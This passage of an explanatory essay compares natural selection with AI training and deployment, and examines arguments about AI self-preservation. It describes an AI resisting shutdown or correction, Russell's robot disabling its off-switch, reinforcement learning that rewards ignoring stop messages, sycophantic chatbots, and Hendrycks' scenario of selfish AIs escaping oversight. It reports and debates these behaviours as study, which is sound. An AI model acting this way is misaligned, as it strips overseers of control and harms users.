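# Natural selection and the selection of AI systems: does either favour human survival?

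## How natural selection, breeding and AI training work

Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more copies of themselves than others, without anyone choosing among them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed the idea in 1858, and it explains how living things, including humans, came to have their bodies and instincts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems develop differently. Engineers adjust them through a procedure called training, companies choose which versions to offer, and customers choose which to use. Several biologists and philosophers nevertheless describe AI development as a form of evolution, and some of them fear that it will end badly for people. Judging that fear requires knowing which parts of AI development fit the definition of selection.

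### The conditions for natural selection

The usual test for natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents in fitness, so successful parents tend to have successful offspring (heredity). Fitness here means only the number of copies a variant leaves relative to the others. The principles do not mention genes, or even life, so it makes sense to ask whether they hold for software.

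One of Darwin's own examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts, was a population of wolves in which the long-legged ones run faster and so catch more prey. Some invented numbers show how it works. Take 100 wolves, 20 of them long-legged. Suppose that for every pup an ordinary wolf raises, a long-legged wolf raises 1.5, that pups have their parents' legs (ignoring the complication of two parents), and that food keeps the population at 100. The 20 long-legged wolves then count for 30 in the next generation and the 80 ordinary ones for 80, so the long-legged share is 30 out of 110, or 27 per cent. The same calculation gives 36 per cent in the second generation and 46 per cent in the third. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the general formula:

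Δp = s × p × (1 − p) / (1 + s × p)

Here p is the share of long-legged wolves, s is their advantage (0.5 in the example) and Δp is the change in the share over one generation. The share does not change if all the wolves are alike (p is 0 or 1), and it changes only by chance if long legs bring no advantage (s is 0). The example also assumes that leg length is inherited. If pups' legs had nothing to do with their parents' legs, the extra pups of the long-legged wolves would not raise the share. Advantages in nature are often far smaller than 50 per cent. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the share would take about 120 generations to rise from 20 to 46 per cent.

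Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of organism that leave the same number of offspring on average, but one breeds twice as fast and takes over. Some populations also meet all three conditions without changing, for instance when each kind does better the rarer it is. So the principles are a good working test but not quite a definition. The fast-breeding case is relevant to software, which can be copied in seconds.

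### What changes when a breeder chooses

Darwin introduced natural selection by first discussing how people breed animals, and *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, follows the same steps. He began with methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite aim and mates only the animals that come closest to it. He then described what he called unconscious selection. An owner who breeds from his best dogs, with no thought of altering the breed, will still alter it if he and his successors continue for long enough. Darwin's most telling example was two flocks of Leicester sheep, both from one breeder's stock. Their owners kept them pure for more than fifty years without meaning to change them, yet the flocks came to look like two different varieties. Natural selection is a short step further, since hunger, cold and predators determine which animals breed without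 anyone choosing.

The arithmetic is the same when a person does the selecting. If a farmer, rather than scarce prey, causes long-legged animals to have 50 per cent more pups than the others, their shares are again 27, 36 and 46 per cent. Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. A person does change the criterion, however. A trait spreads in the wild because it helps its bearers leave offspring there, whereas on a farm it spreads because somebody likes it or can sell it. Darwin wrote that man "selects only for his own good", and the traits that make a breed suit its owner's purposes can leave it worse off.

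A breeder can also be much quicker. If he lets only the long-legged animals breed, and pups fully inherit their parents' leg length, one generation is enough. (For ordinary traits, which pups inherit only in part, biologists predict the result with the breeder's equation.) But he can choose only among variations that have already appeared, and only by traits he can see. Nobody tried to breed a fantail pigeon until a pigeon appeared with a slightly unusual tail. If the animals he keeps also differ from those he rejects inside the body or in temperament, he selects those differences too, without examining them.

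How much of this applies depends on who controls the breeding. Boudry and Friederich treat control of reproduction as the test of domestication. By that test, the house cat is only half domesticated, since most cats find their own mates. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes breeder settings, where people set the criterion of success and control the copying of AI systems, from ecosystem settings, where they do not.

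### How developers make a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. Developers then run enormous amounts of text through the network, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training signal, the measured quantity that training improves, is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text reads "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", a network that gave "mat" a probability of 10 per cent receives a penalty, or loss, of 2.3 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.1). At 50 per cent the loss would be 0.7.

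Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each weight, a program works out the slope: how much the loss would rise or fall if that one number were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction. As a rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A toy model with a single weight w shows how this rule works. Its loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, and training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope at w = 0 is −6, so the rule moves w to 0.6. The next slope is −4.8, which takes w to 1.08, and the third step takes it to 1.46. Over these steps the loss drops from 9 to 5.8, 3.7 and 2.4. Training a language model repeats this for all the weights at once, over a very large number of steps, with a fresh random batch of text each time.

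The resulting system continues text but is not yet an assistant. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may be based on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and that network then scores far more answers than any team of raters could read. For mathematics and programming, the scores can come from automatic checks, which compare an answer with the known result or run the code against tests. In one common scheme, the model tries the same problem several times, and the program compares each score with the average. If one of four attempts is right, it scores 1, the others score 0, and the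 average is 0.25. The program therefore makes the right answer more probable with a strength of 0.75 and each wrong answer less probable with a strength of 0.25. Scores from human preferences and from automatic checks are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want.

Finally, the people developing a model decide which versions to release. They save copies of it at intervals, train variants with different data or settings, test the candidates and offer one or a few of them to the public. Boudry and Friederich point out that a system like GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

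### Why gradient descent is not selection in the strict sense

The wolves and the toy model both improved over three rounds, but in different ways. Long-legged and ordinary wolves lived side by side, and the proportion of long-legged wolves rose, though no individual wolf's legs grew. The toy model had only one w, and the program calculated which way to change it before overwriting 0 with 0.6. Gradient descent therefore has no population or reproduction, and its changes are directed corrections, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help.

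Some researchers think this contrast is overdrawn, and a mathematical result supports them. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights undergo small random mutations. A mutation that does not raise the loss stays, and one that raises it stays only with some probability. As the mutations get smaller, this procedure approaches gradient descent with added random noise, which averages out over many repetitions. Trial and error can therefore follow the same path as calculating the gradient, although it takes many more steps.

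In a long-standing equation from population genetics, due to Russell Lande, a population's average trait changes in the direction that increases fitness, at a rate that depends on how much the population varies. The equation has the same form as gradient descent, with variation in place of the step size. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) proves that gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population if one adds a particular kind of noise to represent genetic drift (the chance fluctuations in small populations). Ordinary training does not include that noise, and Adam, a refinement of gradient descent widely used for language models, needs changes to its formula before the proof covers it. The simulation also depends on interpreting one changing set of weights as a whole population of organisms.

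Arthur uses a broader category, cumulative selection, which covers any process in which a system's features vary, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. His example is a lock with 23 letter wheels. Spinning all the wheels once a second until a given phrase appears would take about 10²⁵ years. Holding each wheel still once it shows the right letter cuts the time to about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock, with no rivals or offspring. Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, though he grants that the gradient biases the variation. Natural selection is then the special case in which a population reproduces. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random starting weights. It treats training as a highly directed selection that strengthens useful patterns and lets the others fade,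 although those patterns do not reproduce either.

This shows that natural selection and gradient descent follow similar paths, but it does not settle what determines the slope they follow, which matters more for predicting what AI systems will be like. For wolves, the slope depends on reproductive success, while in a training run it depends on a loss function that developers wrote. Gradient descent does not favour weights that would make a model more popular with customers, or harder to delete, unless they also reduce that loss. This seems a good enough reason to reserve "selection" for its strict sense and call the other process "training".

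In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. This looks like natural selection, but the answers have no descendants. Each is a sample from one set of weights, and the program discards it after using its score to correct those weights. A closer parallel in biology may be the way an animal steers its own behaviour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry, rejecting a bad choice by taste before poison can kill it.

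### Where selection does act on AI systems

Selection enters when there are several systems and some of them get reused more than others. An equation by the geneticist George Price helps to keep it apart from training. In the form that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses, the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next has two parts:

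change in average z = Cov(f / mean f, z) + average of (z′ − z) over the selected parents

The covariance measures selection, and is positive if systems with a high z also have high fitness f. The second part measures how far offspring (z′) differ from their parents. Suppose a developer has two models that score 50 and 70 on a test, an average of 60, and builds the next model from the better one alone. Selection has added 10 points. Further training then raises the successor's score from 70 to 85, adding 15 more. In biology the second part comes mostly from random mutation and tends to lower fitness. In AI it comes from engineering and can easily be larger than the first.

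The lowest level of real selection is among training runs. Developers try many combinations of data and settings on a small scale and use the best one in the next round. In a method called population-based training, a program does this automatically. It replaces the weights of the worse runs with copies of those from the better runs, then varies the settings slightly. Gradient descent continues within every run, so training and selection act on the same models at the same time.

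Released models form lineages, lines of systems that descend from one another through copying, retraining or redesign. A model's weights often stay fixed while it is in use, and then selection can change only how much people use it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses this as its benchmark case, in which there are two lineages whose behaviour never changes, and the population's average behaviour shifts only because their shares do. The arithmetic is the same as in the wolf example. If an assistant starts with 20 per cent of users, and its user count grows by a factor 1.5 times that of its rivals in each period, it has 46 per cent after three periods. What people typically hear from an AI then changes even though every model stays the same.

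It is less clear what counts as an individual among AI systems. Each wolf faces its own risks, but the running copies of one model share their weights and infrastructure, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) stresses, so one fault can affect all of them at once. A company that retires a model also removes every copy it runs. For some purposes, it is therefore better to count lineages than copies.

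Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, also vary and spread. People share the ones that work, and programs can rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the version that scores best. Agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, vary and spread too, and a successful set-up of instructions, tools and code is easy to copy.

The market is the top level of selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that it meets Lewontin's conditions, since products differ, descend from earlier products, and succeed or fail depending on what customers buy. They doubt that it resembles natural selection in much else. Companies borrow from competitors, so product lineages mix, and engineers can replace a whole design at once, while evolution has to proceed in small steps. Inheritance also differs. A wolf's pups do not inherit what it learned about hunting, but a copied model keeps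 everything the original acquired in training. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, lists this inheritance of acquired traits among the ways evolving AI would differ from organisms.

People make most of the decisions at these levels, though not always the same people, and they don't always have the whole result in mind. The owners of the Leicester sheep also controlled their flocks without having the whole result in mind.

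| Level | What varies | What leaves copies | Who or what decides | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one training run (training, not selection) | The weights of one model, step by step | Nothing; each step overwrites the last | The training signal, through calculated corrections | Seconds per step, up to months per run |
| Among training runs | Data, settings, random starting weights | The best recipe, or the weights of the best run | Developers, or a program that compares test scores | Hours to months |
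| Among released models | Candidate versions and their predecessors | Weights on more servers; data, code and methods in successors | Developers, who choose what to release, extend or retire | Months |
| Among prompts and agents | Instructions, tools, connecting code | Text and code that others reuse | Users, engineers or automatic scoring | Minutes to weeks |
| Among products in a market | Rival models and the services around them | Product lines, and features that competitors imitate | Customers, investors and company managers | Months to years |

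## What each process rewards, and whether human survival is part of it

The formula for the long-legged wolves includes their share of the population and their advantage over other wolves, but not the total number of wolves. A trait can therefore spread while the population shrinks, even if the trait is causing the decline.

### Genes, individuals and species

Suppose that some wolves hunt greedily and raise 1.5 pups for every pup a restrained wolf raises. Greedy hunting also thins out the deer that all the wolves live on, so when a share p of the wolves are greedy, every wolf's number of pups is multiplied by 1 − 0.5p. The shortage affects both kinds equally, so no wolf would ever raise more pups by holding back, and the greedy share climbs from 20 per cent exactly as the long-legged share did. If a purely restrained population exactly replaces itself, the size of this one is multiplied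 by 1 − 0.25p² in each generation. The loss is only 1 per cent at the start, but it reaches 25 per cent once every wolf is greedy, and at that rate 100 wolves dwindle to one in 16 generations.

The t haplotype, a stretch of DNA found in house mice, persists in wild populations even though it does the mice no good. In a male with one copy, it damages the sperm that lack it, so about 90 per cent of his offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile or, with some versions, die before birth.

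Most genes cannot do this. They leave more copies only if they help their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, to stay alive and breed, which is why animals have strong survival instincts. Selection acts less directly on the survival of the species. Groups of restrained wolves may outlast groups of greedy ones, so some selection among groups is possible. But greedy wolves keep outbreeding restrained ones within every mixed group, and groups usually die out and split far more slowly than individuals breed.

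By common estimates, more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, including other kinds of human. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and the Denisovans of Asia and *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia have also died out. Most people with ancestry outside Africa have inherited 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so billions of copies of some Neanderthal genes still exist even though the Neanderthals themselves are extinct.

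Natural selection never rewarded human survival as such. Individuals had to survive in order to breed, but selection did not reward the survival of the species. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun missed this distinction in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where they wrote that natural intelligence emerged because it "improved survival and propagation of the species". The mistake does little harm to their argument, which concerns the instincts of individuals, but it obscures the comparison with AI. The absence of human survival from what AI training rewards can't be what sets the two processes apart, because natural selection didn't reward it either. Natural selection still produced animals that mostly keep themselves alive, because staying alive helped them reproduce. Human welfare might also enter AI training indirectly, as a means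 to something the training does reward.

### Three meanings of "not selected for human welfare"

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent on a training objective as the most salient selection pressure in the making of today's most powerful AI systems. Strictly, this is training rather than selection, but the objective is still the right place to look for what the process rewards. When people say that nobody selects trained models for human welfare, they may mean that the training signal omits welfare, contains only a proxy for it, or rewards it only where it coincides with usefulness. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

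That the signal does not mention welfare is plainly true of next-word prediction. The loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct word, whether the text is a first-aid manual or a ransom note. But this says little about the result. Heylighen points out that the text comes from people, who mostly write what their readers find acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will continue with "wrong" or "evil" because human authors do. Welfare is missing from the formula and present in the data. (Natural selection's criterion does not mention parental love either, and parents love their children.)

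Heylighen overstates this point, however. He considers it highly unlikely that the texts include plans for murder, theft or fraud, but crime novels, war histories and scam emails contain many, and a network that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. A model learns from text how decent and indecent people behave, more than it acquires a settled preference for decency. Later training then strongly influences which behaviour appears by default. At that stage the training signal often does refer to human welfare, since some developers give their models a written "constitution" of ethical rules that includes rules about harm.

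The second claim, that training contains only a proxy for welfare, holds up better. A rater can approve an answer that does nobody any good. Heylighen connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. When universities count publications, for example, researchers publish more and thinner papers. He also cites a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI has to maximise human happiness, measures it by counting smiles, and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Models that learn to please their users already show a milder version of the problem, because they tend to agree with them. Heylighen cites reports of chatbots encouraging people with delusions or suicidal thoughts.

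Living things also rely on proxies. Animals use bitterness as a sign of poison, for example, which fails when a poisonous fruit is sweet. But animals that make this mistake systematically die, so natural selection keeps correcting the sense of taste. No comparable process corrects raters' approval when it diverges from users' welfare. If a model flatters people into bad decisions and they still approve of it, the error lasts until someone at the company notices and changes the training.

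Companies sometimes notice that they have given a system a bad objective. In an online exchange about the Scientific American article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that his employer, Facebook, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as well. He took this as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it proved his own point, since a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both seem right, since the example shows that correction is possible but also that it came years late.

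The third claim concerns usefulness. According to Heylighen, technologies succeed by serving their users' goals. In much everyday use, what users want is also good for them. Someone who asks about a drug interaction, for example, wants a correct answer and benefits from getting one. But users sometimes want things that are bad for themselves, such as flattery, or bad for others. Heylighen gives the example of an assistant that helps a user who is about to lose his job by finding material to blackmail his boss.

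Boudry and Friederich are more optimistic about customers. They note that aviation is fiercely competitive and has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. But each passenger has a strong personal reason to insist, because passengers die in unsafe aircraft. By contrast, a customer who pays more for an AI model that slightly reduces a risk to humanity's survival bears the whole cost and receives roughly one eight-billionth of the benefit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* reaches a similar conclusion about the effort people put into steering their support towards helpful AI. When the benefits are shared equally, people who leave the effort to others do better than those who make it. So rewarding usefulness promotes a good deal of human welfare but does very little to protect human survival, at least as long as the rewards come from individual customers. A government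 can change what is rewarded by making safety a condition of sale.

### Calculating whether selection helps users

We can use the Price equation to measure how well usefulness and welfare coincide. It says that the average of a trait z changes by the covariance of z with relative fitness, plus the average difference in z between offspring and their parents. Let z be the benefit an AI system brings its users, and let its fitness f be how much people reuse it or give it computing power. Suppose there are four equally common variants and each passes on its benefit unchanged, so that the second term is zero. Their fitnesses are 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, with a mean of 1. The table gives two possible sets of benefits.

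| Variant | Fitness | Share before | Share after | Benefit, first case | Benefit, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 2 | 5 |
| B | 0.8 | 25% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1.2 | 25% | 30% | 5 | 3 |
| D | 1.5 | 25% | 37.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Average benefit before | | | | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average benefit after | | | | 3.675 | 3.075 |

The covariance is the average product of each variant's deviations from mean fitness and mean benefit. In the first case, variant A is 0.5 below the mean in fitness and 1.5 below it in benefit, so its product is +0.75. The products for the other three variants are −0.1, +0.3 and −0.25. The four products sum to 0.7, so the covariance is 0.175, and the average benefit rises by exactly this amount. In the second case the products are −0.75, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.75, and the average benefit falls by 0.425.

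The two cases have the same fitnesses and the same changes in shares, and differ only in how fitness is paired with benefit. The equation applies in the same way whether customers, company managers or nobody produced the fitnesses. An unsupervised process could happen to give the first case, and a breeder who chooses badly gets the second, so whether the process counts as natural selection doesn't settle whether it is good for people.

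Selection does reliably raise fitness itself. Harris shows this by putting f in place of z, which yields a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Without mutation, mean fitness increases by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. That increase is 0.145 in both cases here. A company watching only how widely its models spread would see the same improvement whether its users were gaining or losing.

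The equation covers one generation at a time, so it can show a gain that later reverses. In the first case, variant D spreads fastest although its benefit is only 3. If the fitnesses stay the same, the average benefit rises from 3.5 to a peak of 3.71 in the second generation, falls below 3.5 by the sixth, and approaches 3 as D takes over. The second term can also change the outcome. If developers retrain every successor in the second case so that it brings 0.5 more benefit than its parent, the net change is −0.425 + 0.5 = 0.075. They would have to repeat this in each generation to outweigh the effect of their customers' choices.

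### The argument that AI has no drive to survive

One might want to predict the spread of traits such as benefit to users or, more alarmingly, self-preservation behaviour, in which a system acts to avoid being shut down, replaced or changed. A system that resists shutdown could threaten people directly, but several writers argue that there is no reason to expect such a system.

Zador and LeCun distinguish intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, from motivation, which supplies the goal. They argue that the wish to survive and dominate comes from evolution, and that AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". Evidence from animals gives the argument some support. Orangutans are highly intelligent and largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance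 seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

Heylighen bases this on autopoiesis, or self-production, the biologists' term for the way a living body constantly rebuilds itself out of food. If the process stops, the body dies. Natural selection eliminated the bodies that did not maintain this process and left the rest with an urge to do so. A language model takes its goals from users' prompts and does nothing to keep itself running. If the power fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff deal with the problem. Heylighen adds that competition for users, if anything, favours servile systems over domineering ones.

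Boudry and Friederich also contrast AI with domestic animals. After thousands of years of breeding for docility, cattle still struggle against slaughter because breeders started with wild animals that already had a survival instinct, whereas AI has no wild ancestors. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, restates the domestication argument and attributes the idea that AI would fear death to people projecting animal instincts onto machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the same explanation for stories about AI developing a will to survive.

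Heylighen's argument assumes that AI systems have not had to survive on their own and that only such a history produces a tendency to survive. The first premise is fair in a breeder setting, where people control the copying, but it would be false in an ecosystem setting. The second is more doubtful, even on his own account, because if language models take over human values from human text, they can also take over its writers' fear of death. The philosopher Bostrom lists inheritance from a human template as one source of an AI's motives. He was thinking of a detailed copy of a brain, and learning from text is a much looser kind of copying, but there is a great deal of human text to learn from.

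### Why a system without the instinct might still avoid shutdown

The best-known reply does not depend on an inherited instinct. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. By the standard of that goal, being switched off is very bad, because the robot could no longer play. If it is clever enough to foresee this, it will act to prevent it. For the same reason, it will protect its goal from being changed and gather energy and materials, whoever owns them.

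In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, including staying in existence, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argued that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future will care about its own survival "to some degree" in a fairly wide range of conditions. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because agents can pursue an aim without having a drive to do so, as most people do when they file their tax returns. A software agent, which can copy itself, may accept losing one running copy as long as another continues with the same goal.

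Bostrom agrees with LeCun that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. His second thesis, orthogonality, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. LeCun concludes from this that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, while Bostrom concludes that it can serve goals nobody would have wished for. They disagree about whether an agent with a harmless-looking goal would also try to preserve itself.

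Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It scores 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it sets off at once, its expected score is 0.90. If it first disables the off-switch, and doing so carries a 1 per cent chance that the delivery fails, its expected score is 0.99, so disabling the switch is better. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and within such a model it is, but the conclusion depends on the numbers. If tampering carries a 15 per cent chance of failure instead, the expected score is 0.85 and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. It also does better to leave the switch alone if the chance of failure stays at 1 per cent but the designers subtract 0.5 for tampering, which lowers the expected score to 0.49.

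LeCun replied, in effect, that designers will subtract the 0.5. He wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that the robot has no further reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Zador added that attacking people is risky for a machine that is not all-powerful, since they may retaliate. Russell doubted that anyone can write down everything that matters in advance. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, said the dispute was about whether people can handle the gap between the goals they give machines and what they value. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. By then, the participants were no longer discussing natural selection.

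Philosophers have since examined whether agents are likely to pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, yet he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that agents have sets of goals. Staying on may help an AI fetch coffee but still conflict with its goals as a whole, if they include obeying its owner. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds none of the leading defences of the thesis strong enough to support the prediction that AI will disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more favourable. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little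 unless we know what the agent wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Gallow also tested the thesis formally. He let an agent's desires vary at random and asked whether perfect rationality would still bias its choices. He found no bias towards survival or gathering resources. An agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible, for example, would be late if it stopped to collect resources first. But he did find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices open, and preserving the agent's existing desires. The last bias makes his result less reassuring, because developers correct a faulty model by retraining it, which changes whatever in the model plays the part of desires. An agent might therefore accept being switched off and still resist correction. However, a trained model's goals depend on its training and are not random,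 as Gallow acknowledges before setting the point aside.

### Heylighen's answer from the frame problem

Heylighen also disputes the instrumental argument, but unlike LeCun, he rejects the separation of intelligence from values. His reason is the frame problem, which is that it is impossible to examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰ or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. No machine could check all of these to find the best one for its goal.

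Animals cope because their many values, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, direct their attention to the few things that matter at the moment. Language models cope by going straight to continuations that human writing makes plausible. Heylighen argues that this rules out Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns people into raw material. To remove every obstacle, such a machine would first have to compile an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and then work out how its countermeasures interfere with one another. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

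The conclusion is a serious objection to arguments that assume a machine that computes the best of all possible plans, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments do not assume one. Chess programs beat every human player without going through 10⁸⁸ sequences, and a robot needs to look only one step ahead to work out that it cannot deliver coffee while switched off. Even if a robot cannot protect itself against every conceivable obstacle, it may still be able to stop one person from reaching the switch.

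Heylighen's remaining claim is that models will choose plausible intermediate steps, meaning ones that ordinary human norms allow. This is a claim about training data and habits, and he grants that an assistant might resort to blackmail for its user unless developers train it not to. The claim is also weaker for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards results as well as resemblance to human text. Suppose a model tries a long task four times, and each time a routine message tells it to stop. In three attempts it stops and scores 0. In the fourth it ignores the message, finishes the task and scores 1. Training then makes the model more likely to ignore the message. The model would be learning to stay on because the scoring counted an obedient stop as a failure, without an evolved instinct or any reasoning about its goals. Developers could score an obedient stop as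 a success instead, if they anticipated the problem. Finding out how often this happens with real models requires shutdown experiments.

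## The argument that competition will favour AI systems harmful to humans

A robot might disable its off-switch because it has inferred that it must stay on to fetch coffee. Competition could make this behaviour common even if no robot made that inference, because buyers might prefer whichever robots deliver the most coffee. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them.

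Hendrycks uses "natural selection" more broadly than its strict definition, to include cases in which people choose which systems to copy. His critics think much of the argument's force depends on this broader use.

### From variation to loss of control

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. He argues that they will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and because a group of differing systems usually makes better decisions than a single system. He therefore thinks a world of many AI systems is more likely than one in which a single all-powerful system suddenly escapes from a laboratory. He also argues that new systems will resemble old ones, because developers copy weights, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals, and that some systems will spread further than others.

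He illustrates this with web browsers. Google Chrome gained users by adding tabs, pop-up blockers and extensions, while Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The example shows that technologies can meet Lewontin's conditions, but it is an odd start for a pessimistic argument, because the browsers that won were mostly better for their users.

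Hendrycks is pessimistic because he expects competition to weaken human oversight. In his story, companies at first check everything their AI systems produce. After months with nothing to correct, they stop checking to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, such as running a marketing campaign, and let the systems use bank accounts and hire and fire staff. A company that holds back loses business to those that don't, and rivalry between states puts the same pressure on governments and armies.

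Competition affects which AI systems people adopt. Hendrycks compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one that only has to avoid getting caught. Suppose an illegal shortcut brings in 10, with a fine of 50 if the agent is caught. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, the shortcut is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 on average, and the unscrupulous agent takes it. If the chance is 30 per cent, the shortcut is worth −5 and the agent leaves it alone. The law-abiding agent gains 0 in both cases, so the unscrupulous one never does worse on average, as long as it judges the odds correctly. But its advantage disappears when enforcement is good, and it then does worse if running such an agent costs its owner money, for instance through higher insurance premiums or lost customers.

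Hendrycks supports the second premise with examples from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon die out. Animals do sometimes help one another, mainly when they are relatives or can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from AI systems that surpass them at everything, because such systems would not be related to people and might eventually not need their help.

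In the last step of the argument, selfish systems gain influence. They might persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability, or become so embedded in power grids and finance that nobody dares to remove them. Once AI systems design their successors, people have less say over what the successors are like. This could also happen quickly, because how much a population evolves depends on the number of generations, and a generation of software can take minutes. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build safe systems, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete the safe ones.

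He admits that it is hard to predict how severe the consequences would be. The argument gives more reason to expect that humans will lose influence than that they will die out. It also leaves open the possibility that governments could prevent the competition by coordinating on an unprecedented scale.

### What "selfish" means without a motive

The lancet liver fluke is a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke then continues its life in the animal's liver. Although the fluke intends none of this, Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps spread the fluke's own genetic information, often at the expense of others. He applies the word to AI in the same sense, and writes that when an AI takes over someone's job, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent.

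*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, goes further and counts as selfish any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder for humans to understand, so even a thoroughly obedient research assistant can be selfish by this definition.

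Defining selfishness by its effects is legitimate, and biologists do it too. But in stating his conclusion, Hendrycks says that selfish AI systems will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motives. A spreadsheet program that puts a bookkeeper out of work has spread at a human's expense, yet nobody expects it to resist deletion. Hendrycks would have to show that the traits that make AI systems spread also give them a general tendency to act against people. Usefulness and low cost can make a system spread without giving it that tendency.

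Boudry and Friederich make a related point about cocker spaniels, which are common because people like their floppy ears. The breed's genes are selfish in the biologists' sense, and one could say that they manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, but that description adds nothing to the explanation.

### Cowen's request for a model

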